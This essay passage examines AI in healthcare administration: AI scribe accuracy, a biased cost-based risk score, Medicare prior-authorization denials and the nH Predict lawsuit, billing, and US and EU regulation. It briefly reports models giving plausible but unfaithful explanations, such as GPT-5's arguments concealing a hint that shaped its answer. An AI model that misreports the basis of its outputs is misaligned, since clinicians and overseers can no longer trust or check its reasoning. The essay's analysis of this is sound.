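Defenders of AI scribes reply that doctors also forget things, copy old text and write notes hours after the visit. They are right that AI notes should be compared with real notes, not perfect ones. In 2020, before ambient scribes were common, Sigall Bell and colleagues published a survey of 22,889 US patients who had read their own visit notes. About one in five reported a mistake, and about two-fifths of those called it serious. Patients can be wrong about what counts as a mistake, and many had read several notes, so the one-in-five figure isn't an error rate per note. Even so, the survey shows that records were far from reliable before LLMs wrote them.

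Direct comparisons of AI and human notes give conflicting results. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, according to The Hospitalist. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, who all list an affiliation with the AI scribe vendor Suki AI, found hardly any difference between an AI scribe's notes and specialists' notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes scored higher.

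| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated back-pain visit (widest of five gaps) | 20.3 out of 50 | 43.8 out of 50 |
| 97 visits in five specialties | 4.20 out of 5 | 4.25 out of 5 |
| 18 outpatient appointments | 37.1 out of 40 | 34.6 out of 40 |

The test conditions explain some of the disagreement. NEJM Clinician notes that two of the five simulated visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. Real clinics also have accents and noise, and the test was fair in that the clinicians worked from the same recordings. But people probably take more care over a note written for a study than doctors do in a busy clinic. The 18 outpatient notes by clinicians came from ordinary practice, so they are a more realistic standard, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

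The total scores also combine accuracy with presentation. In the outpatient comparison, the AI notes had their largest advantages in organisation (4.67 against 3.89 out of 5) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94), but scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Good organisation helps the next reader, but it may also make a false sentence more convincing.

In the study of simulated records, raters found 11 errors in the AI summaries and apparently 12 in the clinicians' summaries. They rated the AI summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases, often because it was clear and left out nothing important, so clinicians' summaries can have omissions too.

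These comparisons mostly use the AI's draft, but the patient's record contains the version that a clinician has signed. Suppose, again with invented rates, that two in every 1,000 human-written notes contain a serious error that nobody corrects, and that an AI scribe puts a serious error in five of every 1,000 drafts. The signed AI notes would be better than the human ones only if reviewers caught more than 60% of the scribe's errors. AI notes can therefore be justified even if the drafts are worse than human notes, but showing this requires a figure for c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, which hospitals rarely have.

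Before buying a scribe, a hospital could test how well its own doctors catch these errors. The doctors would conduct practice visits and review draft notes with planted inventions and omissions, under normal time pressure, and the hospital would count how many of each they caught. If they caught most of the inventions but few of the omissions, the hospital could have them confirm a short list of items from memory before seeing the draft, such as allergies, drug changes and the patient's main worry. The list would take up some of the 20 minutes saved, so a hospital that wanted to keep the whole saving would have to accept the errors its doctors miss.

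## Coverage, billing, scheduling and allocation of care

A wrong note harms a patient only when somebody acts on it, but the output of some administrative software directly determines who gets care, when they get it or who pays. Such software is therefore the hardest test of the argument for administrative use, which assumes that errors in such work do little harm and that people can reverse them.

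### A score that predicted spending

Many US health systems offer their sickest patients extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to pick candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software computed a risk score from insurance data, such as diagnoses, drugs and past bills, and did not use race. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered many of the others for a place.

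The developers had trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care over the next year. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need, since sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers already have the figures. The model also predicted cost well, because care for Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

At the score that guaranteed a place, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure.

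Spending measures the care people receive, and Black patients received less. They cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. For example, of two people with equally severe diabetes and heart failure, one might see two specialists and cost $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $10,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the second may need the nurse more.

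To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team found the fault by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. This required scores, medical records and later bills for the same people, which outsiders rarely get, but not explanations of individual scores. Such explanations would probably have been reassuring, since a faithful one might have listed two hospital stays, insulin and visits to a kidney specialist, all sensible signs of serious illness. It would not have shown that another patient never had those specialist visits.

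The target, next year's health care costs, was stated plainly, but it was still the wrong thing to predict. Once somebody became suspicious, the researchers could trace the bias to the choice of target because they knew what it was. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that such convenient proxies could be an important source of bias in many other settings.

The manufacturer worked with the researchers to build a version that instead predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. That helped later patients, but not those who had already missed care. Most of them would never have known that a score had ranked them, so they had no refusal to appeal. The doctors who reviewed candidates corrected only a small part of the bias.

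### Asking the insurer first

Patients can at least see when an insurer refuses to cover their care. Under *prior authorisation*, the insurer pays for certain treatments only if it has approved them beforehand. The doctor's office sends a request with supporting records, and the insurer or a contractor compares it with the coverage rules. Software may approve the request if the case is clear, or pass it to a nurse or doctor. A patient can appeal a denial. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of Americans on Medicare, rejected appeals go automatically to an independent reviewer.

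Prior authorization has a legitimate purpose, since some treatments are useless and expensive. The question is how often insurers refuse treatments they should approve. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the totals that insurers reported to the government. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests to enter a skilled nursing facility after a hospital stay.

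| Medicare Advantage requests | Denied | Denials that patients or doctors appealed | Appealed denials that insurers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing admission, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This figure covers fewer insurers and only one type of request, so it doesn't show that initial decisions have improved.

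A reversal rate measures how often appeals succeed, though critics often treat it as the rate at which insurers wrongly deny care. Of 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, insurers would deny 120, about 22 of those patients would appeal, and about 21 would win. If every reversal counts as an error, insurers were wrong in 17% of their denials if the 98 that nobody appealed were all correct, and in 95% if those were wrong as often as the appealed ones. But a reversal doesn't prove that the denial was wrong. The first request may have lacked a document, or the insurer may have given way to avoid the independent reviewer, whose disagreement can lower a plan's public quality rating.

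Even a successful appeal doesn't fully undo a denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) puts the average delay from an initial denial at five to six days, and many patients pay for each extra day in hospital. The Medicare Rights Center, a patients' group, notes that 17% of people who appealed a skilled nursing denial waited ten days or more for a decision. Even if the insurer later pays for rehabilitation, an 85-year-old with a broken hip could lose a week in which they should have been learning to walk again.

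### What the nH Predict case has and hasn't established

The best-known dispute over software in coverage decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and projects how many days of care the patient will need.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, summarises the allegations. Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, allegedly because of the algorithm, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against such denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The "90% error rate" in many headlines comes from the allegation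 about appeals, which no court has confirmed.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation that nH Predict makes coverage determinations, calling it a "faulty premise". In its *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later. The surviving claims concern only whether UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, design and oversight, but not its data, rules or source code.

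The plaintiffs' case depends on who made the decision, so they could win without anyone explaining a single projection, and even a perfect explanation of why the tool projected 19 days wouldn't defeat their claim. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for their motion to represent a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. One measure of loss in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) is the extra premium that members paid for a review process they allegedly didn't get, though a refund would come too late to help anyone recover from a fracture.

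Official figures on naviHealth are concerning, but they don't separate the algorithm's effect from other causes. The inspector general found that naviHealth denied 14% of skilled nursing requests, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves, and that insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. The court also cited a Senate report finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

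However, Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that the contractor's denial rates were far higher for long-term hospitals (73%) and inpatient rehabilitation (68%). UnitedHealth gave the court a sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict in either setting, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. Company policy, staff targets or stricter criteria could therefore explain some or all of the excess denials in skilled nursing too.

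### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional, government-run Medicare seldom requires doctors to get approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 it started a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims* reports that 14 kinds of treatment now need approval, including steroid injections for pain. Six technology companies review the requests with AI, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

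Some Medicare spending is wasteful. The Financial Express article *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites a KFF analysis in which Medicare's average payment for skin substitutes, used on chronic wounds, rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

The companies' pay is more troubling, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes two safeguards: a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. The appeal safeguard is weak if few people appeal. In 2022, patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of denials under traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation rules. At that rate, a company that wrongly denied 100 requests would face about six appeals and keep its payment for the rest,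 unless Medicare caught the errors another way.

TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, citing a research letter in *JAMA*, reports that use of the selected services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with others. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the first six months. The researchers couldn't tell whether the lost treatments were wasteful. The figures would look the same whether software had blocked useless injections, software had blocked useful ones, or doctors had stopped requesting them.

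The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for records about the pilot. The group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says the records reveal widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. The agency's letters to contractors support part of this. In February it told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. It told the Arizona contractor that no decision letters had gone out, and questioned blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns" in Washington. The contractors that replied blamed a rushed start, and Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients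 used to get within about two weeks.

Patients who got a blank letter were given no reasons, but the opacity of deep networks did not cause this. A working portal and a competent clerk would have helped them more than any method of interpreting a model.

In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the pilot's founding document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The pilot was still running in November 2026, and its funding was up for renewal by 11 December.

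### Who waits in the overbooked slot

Appointment scheduling looks much safer than the uses discussed above. To avoid losing time to missed appointments, some clinics use software that predicts which patients are likely to miss theirs and books two of them into one slot.

Suppose visits last 20 minutes and the model predicts that two patients each have a 40% chance of not coming. If the clinic books only one of them into a slot, the doctor is idle 40% of the time. If it books both, the doctor is idle only when neither comes, which happens 16% of the time if their absences are unrelated. But 36% of the time both come, and one has to wait. A patient who comes has a 60% chance of finding the other there and, if so, an even chance of being seen second, so the average wait is six minutes, before any delays accumulate. Patients with a low predicted risk of not coming get their own slots and avoid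 this added wait.

Patients with a high predicted risk of missing an appointment have often missed earlier visits because of unreliable transport, hourly work or childcare. Michele Samorani and colleagues used data from a clinic where Black patients missed more appointments, and found that standard predictive overbooking made Black patients wait roughly 30% longer than others. When the researchers set the scheduling program to minimise the wait of whichever group waited longer, the gap disappeared at almost no cost to the clinic.

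Scheduling is low-risk in the sense that one long wait is a minor harm, but the harm can grow. A patient who has to leave for work before the doctor sees her may go undiagnosed, and her record will show another missed visit, which raises her predicted risk of missing the next one. An explanation such as "you have missed two of your last five appointments" would be true and easy to understand, but she would still be in the overbooked slot. The clinic could instead use the prediction to decide whom to telephone or offer a lift, so that an error would lead only to an unneeded call or offer.

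### Fuller notes and higher bills

Doctors in the United States bill for office visits by complexity, and Medicare pays roughly $35 to $40 more for a level 4 visit than for a level 3. A visit for one stable chronic illness usually qualifies as level 3, while a visit for two qualifies as level 4 if the doctor also manages a prescription.

Suppose a man sees his doctor about his blood pressure and mentions his diabetes. An AI scribe writes, "Type 2 diabetes, stable, continue metformin," which raises the visit to billing level 4. If the doctor asked about his sugar readings and decided to keep the dose, the software has recorded work that a tired doctor might have left out of the note. But Medicare has paid for work that nobody did if she only nodded. The note can be identical in both cases, so only the recording would show whether she did the work.

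Early evidence suggests that billing rises when physicians adopt AI scribes. Riverside Health, a hospital system in Virginia, reported in 2025 that its physicians' billed work rose by 11% after it adopted a scribe, and that they recorded 14% more of the diagnoses that raise payments to insurers. Jay Holmgren and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in 2026 that physicians who adopted scribes billed for modestly more work each week, partly because they saw more patients, and that insurers did not reject more of their claims. Neither comparison was randomised, so the physicians who chose the software may have differed from the rest.

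Supporters of scribes attribute the increase to better documentation of work that doctors always did but had no time to write down. Steady rejection rates are consistent with that explanation, but almost as consistent with overcharging, because insurers check whether the note supports the code and seldom whether the note is true. Concern about overcharging has a precedent. In 2024 the inspector general estimated that Medicare Advantage insurers had collected $7.5 billion for 2023 based on diagnoses that appeared only in health assessments and chart reviews, with no other record of care for the condition.

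Auditors could distinguish between the two readings by comparing a sample of bills with recordings of the visits, where patients agree and the recordings still exist. They could also check whether the newly recorded illnesses come with the tests and prescriptions that real ones need. The diagnosis behind an overpayment may stay in the patient's record even after the insurer recovers the money.

### Reasons that a patient can contest

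Explanations matter for fairness, largely regardless of a model's accuracy. When an institution refuses someone a treatment that it gives to others, it owes her an explanation, so that she can argue that the facts are wrong or that the criterion should not be used. A score alone doesn't tell her which facts or criteria to dispute. If a simple rule could allocate the treatment instead, the institution may have to use the rule even if it is somewhat less accurate.

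Babic and colleagues agree with this conclusion, although they think the enthusiasm for explainable AI in medicine is overstated. Their example, as HealthExec summarises it, is using predictions of kidney failure to decide who gets dialysis when there are more patients than machines. They would use an interpretable model from the outset and accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of "procedural fairness".

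Kidney transplant allocation shows how a readable rule can be challenged and corrected. In the United States, adults can start to accumulate waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. For years, a standard formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A result of 18 became 20.9, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to start accumulating time. Anyone could read the multiplier, and critics attacked it until the transplant system banned it in 2022. Hospitals then backdated the waiting time of more than 14,000 Black patients. Backdating couldn't help those who had already died, but it was more than the patients passed over by the cost-based score received.

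Giving patients reasons they can contest can also recover some of the accuracy lost by using a simple rule, so it is useful to compare systems by the errors that remain after appeal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a black box decides 80 of 1,000 cases wrongly and a simple rule decides 100 wrongly. If patients who can see the rule find false entries in their records and get 30 of the errors corrected, 70 remain. Patients assessed by the black box might get only 5 corrected, leaving 75.

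Blackman and Veerapen describe the dispute about justice as one over whether to criticise the reasoning behind an output or the process that produced it. Obermeyer's team criticised a process and found an injustice that no patient could have detected from her own score, but their method gave patients no way to challenge their own cases. A readable rule would not have exposed the fault by itself, since a rule that adds five points for high spending would be just as biased as a deep network that predicts spending. A fair system for allocating care needs both audits across groups and reasons for individuals.

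### How long the reviewer has

Insurers can reply that the model only sorts the requests, and that a clinician reads the record and tells the patient why the insurer has refused. If that happens, the model's opacity does not disadvantage the patient.

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment claims in two months with the help of a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes the criticism and says that the system speeds up payment for routine services that patients have already received. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a federal court in October to let them sue as a class of 3 million. No court has ruled that the denials were unlawful, but nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the reason for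 a denial made that fast has to come from the software.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the algorithm. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to a reviewer's average, she would have to shorten other patients' stays to extend one beyond that margin.

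Proper review looks affordable. If doctors had spent 15 minutes on each of the 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, they would have needed about a million hours, or some 570 doctors working full time, for plans with 33 million members. The actual total would be somewhat higher because doctors would also review requests they ended up approving.

Even with enough time, a reviewer who sees "deny" first may search the record for something to justify it instead of forming her own judgment, as GPT-4V found reasons for whatever the skin-cancer network had predicted. An insurer could test for this by giving a second doctor a random sample of the same requests without the software's recommendation. If the second doctor approves many that the first refused, the first doctor's letters are plausible explanations of decisions the software made.

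### Which tasks pass

Unexplainable models are acceptable for sending appointment reminders, checking for missing documents and predicting who needs a phone call, because their errors do little harm and someone soon notices them. They are mostly acceptable for automatically approving treatment too, since a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money and leaves the choice with the patient and her doctor. In 2025, insurers pledged to expand immediate approvals by 2027.

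Billing software doesn't need to explain each code, but it is acceptable only if auditors compare its codes with what happened in the visit. Overbooking software doesn't need to explain each output either, but it is acceptable only if the clinic measures which patients wait longer and corrects the difference.

Refusing treatment, ending a covered stay or choosing who gets scarce extra care can harm a patient as much as a wrong diagnosis. Appeals come late or never, and patients passed over because of a score may not know there was a decision to appeal. In these tasks, an unexplained model can be used to sort requests or flag neglected patients. A refusal should come from a published rule, or from a clinician who has read the record, can overrule the software without penalty and signs reasons the patient can dispute.

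## Where laws and professional rules draw the line

A regulator concerned about unexplained outputs can require an explanation of each output, disclosure of how the system was built and tested, human review, or proof that the system works. For a pneumonia score of 0.91, it could require the reason for that score, a list of the hospitals that supplied the training films, a radiologist's own reading of the film, or a trial. Most rules combine some of these requirements, but few require an explanation of the output. Blackman and Veerapen describe the legal debate as a dispute over whether explanation is an obligation or only good practice. As of December 2026, whether it is an obligation depends on the country and often on what the vendor says its software is for.

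### When a doctor's review can replace the FDA's

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from US device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's reading of that exemption. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January and a slightly corrected version on 29 January. It isn't legally binding, but it tells vendors which products the agency intends to pursue. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

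1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, not a patient, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

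The X-ray network fails the first criterion, and explaining its output would not change that. A CURB-65 calculator is much more likely to meet the criteria, because the doctor enters every item herself and can see the points each one adds.

Under the fourth criterion, software can avoid FDA review if it explains its advice well enough for a doctor to check it. Software that fails this criterion can still be sold, but the FDA treats it as a device and asks about its safety and effectiveness. Most AI devices pass this review by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which can take far less evidence than a trial like MASAI. A black box that goes through the review doesn't need to explain its advice.

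Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for this exemption. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. A program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking and blood pressure may be exempt, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device. A sepsis alarm is also a device, even if its formula is as easy to read as Epic's weighted sum.

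The main change in January concerned software that gives one answer instead of a list. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach. The FDA still holds that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third criterion. But it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

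The weak point is that the vendor first judges whether only one option is appropriate. But lists of options aren't clearly safer. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more often when GPT-4 gave five possibilities than when it gave one.

### What an opaque model has to show

The guidance doesn't mention language models. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) says the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence either. But the guidance does list "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a vendor might describe, so a learned model can qualify for the exemption in principle.

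The FDA says the vendor should explain in plain language what the inputs are, how the method works, who was in the data and how the software performed in validation studies. This applies even to very complex products and to those whose workings are a trade secret. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. The FDA adds that professionals benefit from understanding how the logic was applied to the patient, for instance which of the patient's findings match which criteria in a guideline.

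Most of that is transparency, which a black box's maker can supply, but one of the FDA's examples goes further. In it, a program reads a woman's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and publishes a summary of its performance. The FDA classes the program as a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, leaves out details of the data such as breast density and ethnicity, and doesn't show the doctor the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

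A vendor could respond by adding feature scores or by having a language model list its reasons. But the FDA's guidance includes no test of whether the listed variables influenced the recommendation. The agency suggests usability testing in some cases, which can show whether doctors understand a display but not whether the display is accurate. In the hint test, a doctor could have had plenty of time to review GPT-5's arguments without learning about the hint. This is probably the largest gap in the US approach, because the exemption rests on the doctor's ability to review the real basis for the recommendation. The FDA could narrow this gap by asking vendors to change the listed variables and report how often the recommendation changes.

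The FDA also expects recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. In one example, a program that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis becomes a device if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from such sources. Verification would be hard for a language model that answers from its weights, since outsiders can't search its training text. It would be easier for a model that retrieves a dated guideline and shows how the patient matches it, although the model's weights still affect which guideline it retrieves.

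These answers may change. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, announced in January that work was under way on a "new regulatory framework for AI", and the agency's August discussion paper on generative AI invited comments without settling anything.

### A disclosure rule with two years of life

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), regulates disclosure through its certification of the software that holds patients' records. Its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support. According to Healthcare Dive, developers had to let users see information such as a tool's value, proper use, known risks and maintenance. These "source attributes" became known as the AI model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health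 IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) notes that the duty covered predictive tools supplied as part of certified software, so a tool that a hospital bought separately could fall outside it.

A buyer of a sepsis model could have learned from a model card where the developer had tested the model and which data it used, but not why one patient got a score of 0.91. The rule had a wide reach, since 99% of US hospitals reported having a certified record system in 2024.

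ONC proposed withdrawing these duties in December 2025 and did so in its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026 and effective 28 December. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes the source attributes, users' right to access and modify them, and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. After public comment, ONC kept this cut but dropped many others, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34.

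One of the agency's reasons was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. At the proposal stage, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

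Low use by clinicians is weak evidence against model cards. A doctor on a shift has little reason to open one, just as she has little reason to read the validation report for the blood analyser. The committee that decides whether to buy the tool and the auditor who investigates it later do need the card, though each might read it only once. ONC would have a stronger argument if it had shown that they ignored it too.

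Hospitals can still ask for the information. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says that many of the removed capabilities will now depend on contracts and market expectations. A large hospital group can probably require a model card in its contract, while a rural hospital may have to take what the vendor offers. Without the information, hospitals will also find it harder to meet some of their legal duties. A 2024 federal civil-rights rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to do that they need to know the tools' inputs.

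### State laws that put a person behind each denial

US states have focused on insurers' refusals to cover care, and mostly require human review. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since 1 January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history, circumstances and own doctor's recommendation.

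Insurers may still use AI in the process, but the software must draw on the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review its performance. None of these rules requires anyone to explain the model. A separate part of California law requires the insurer to give the patient the clinical reasons for a denial and the criteria it used.

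That division of labour makes sense, since the reviewer can give reasons even if the software can't. But the statute sets no minimum time for the review, so a cursory one might technically comply. It also leaves out many patients, because federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage and the plans that large employers fund themselves. California therefore can't regulate most of the coverage disputes described earlier. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the same subject in 2025, but their wording differs on how much of a denial software may decide.

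### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software can enter that class as a device, because Article 6(1) covers AI in products, including medical devices, that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The EU's device rules normally require this assessment for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

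Software can also enter the class through Annex III, a list of uses. Its health entries cover:

- public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare;
- risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance;
- the sorting of emergency calls, the dispatch of ambulances and the triage of emergency patients.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply to them directly.

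Article 13 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that hospitals and other users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps to explain an output. That qualifier suggests that a system without this ability isn't automatically illegal. A reasonable minimum is that the user knows what a score of 0.91 means, how often such scores are right and for which patients. It is debatable whether the user must also learn why this film got 0.91.

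Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its outputs. The right to override is useful, but Jabbour's experiment suggests that people may not use it when they should. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. It therefore combines disclosure, human review and proof of performance, and treats explanations of single outputs mainly as support for these three.

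Article 6(3) comes closest to a legal category of low-risk administrative work. It exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The Act's recitals mention sorting incoming documents, spotting duplicates, polishing the language of a finished text, and indexing or translating files.

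Suppose a regional health authority decides who qualifies for home nursing. Software that sorts the applications by type is exempt. Software that summarises each applicant's record for the caseworker can influence the outcome, for example by leaving out two recent falls, even though its task looks preparatory. If it also rates how frail the applicant is, it loses the exemption, because the Act always treats systems on this list as high-risk when they profile people (automatically evaluate personal characteristics, including health).

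The maker decides whether its product qualifies for the exemption and has to document the assessment. The exemption applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so a medical device that needs outside assessment stays high-risk however small its task.

### Who can demand reasons in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. For health data, exceptions normally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 15 entitles patients subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

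The Court of Justice explained that phrase in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found the customer's finances inadequate. The credit agency wouldn't say much about how it had reached that result.

The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, since hardly anyone could understand it, but it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data. If the agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's.

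This comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations, since a merely plausible explanation would not describe the principles "actually applied". Developers of a black-box model can still comply by providing counterfactual explanations, at least when the model has a few clear inputs. Counterfactuals work less well when inputs interact, and the search for the right ones becomes open-ended when a language model's input is 40 pages of notes.

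The ruling has limited application in medicine, however, because Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions. It does not apply when a doctor weighs an output with other evidence. In an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right when a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could in theory apply to a clinic that follows its software almost every time, though the clinic would argue that its doctors make the decisions.

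Mesinovic and colleagues report growing agreement that the GDPR and national health laws require clinicians to understand the medically relevant factors behind a model's output, even when it is only a recommendation. Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR don't contain this requirement, so it would have to come from other provisions or from a doctor's ordinary obligations to patients.

Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. If the output of an AI system listed in Annex III contributes to a decision that someone believes significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right, too, may not cover why the model gave its output.

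The article also oddly excludes most cancer detectors, because they are high-risk as medical devices and aren't listed in Annex III. If a public authority refused a woman home nursing with the help of AI, she could use the article, but she couldn't if her doctor recommended surgery partly because of such a detector. She would then have to rely on her doctor's duty to explain the treatment, which covers the doctor's reasons but not how the detector reached its result.

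### What health bodies and the profession ask for

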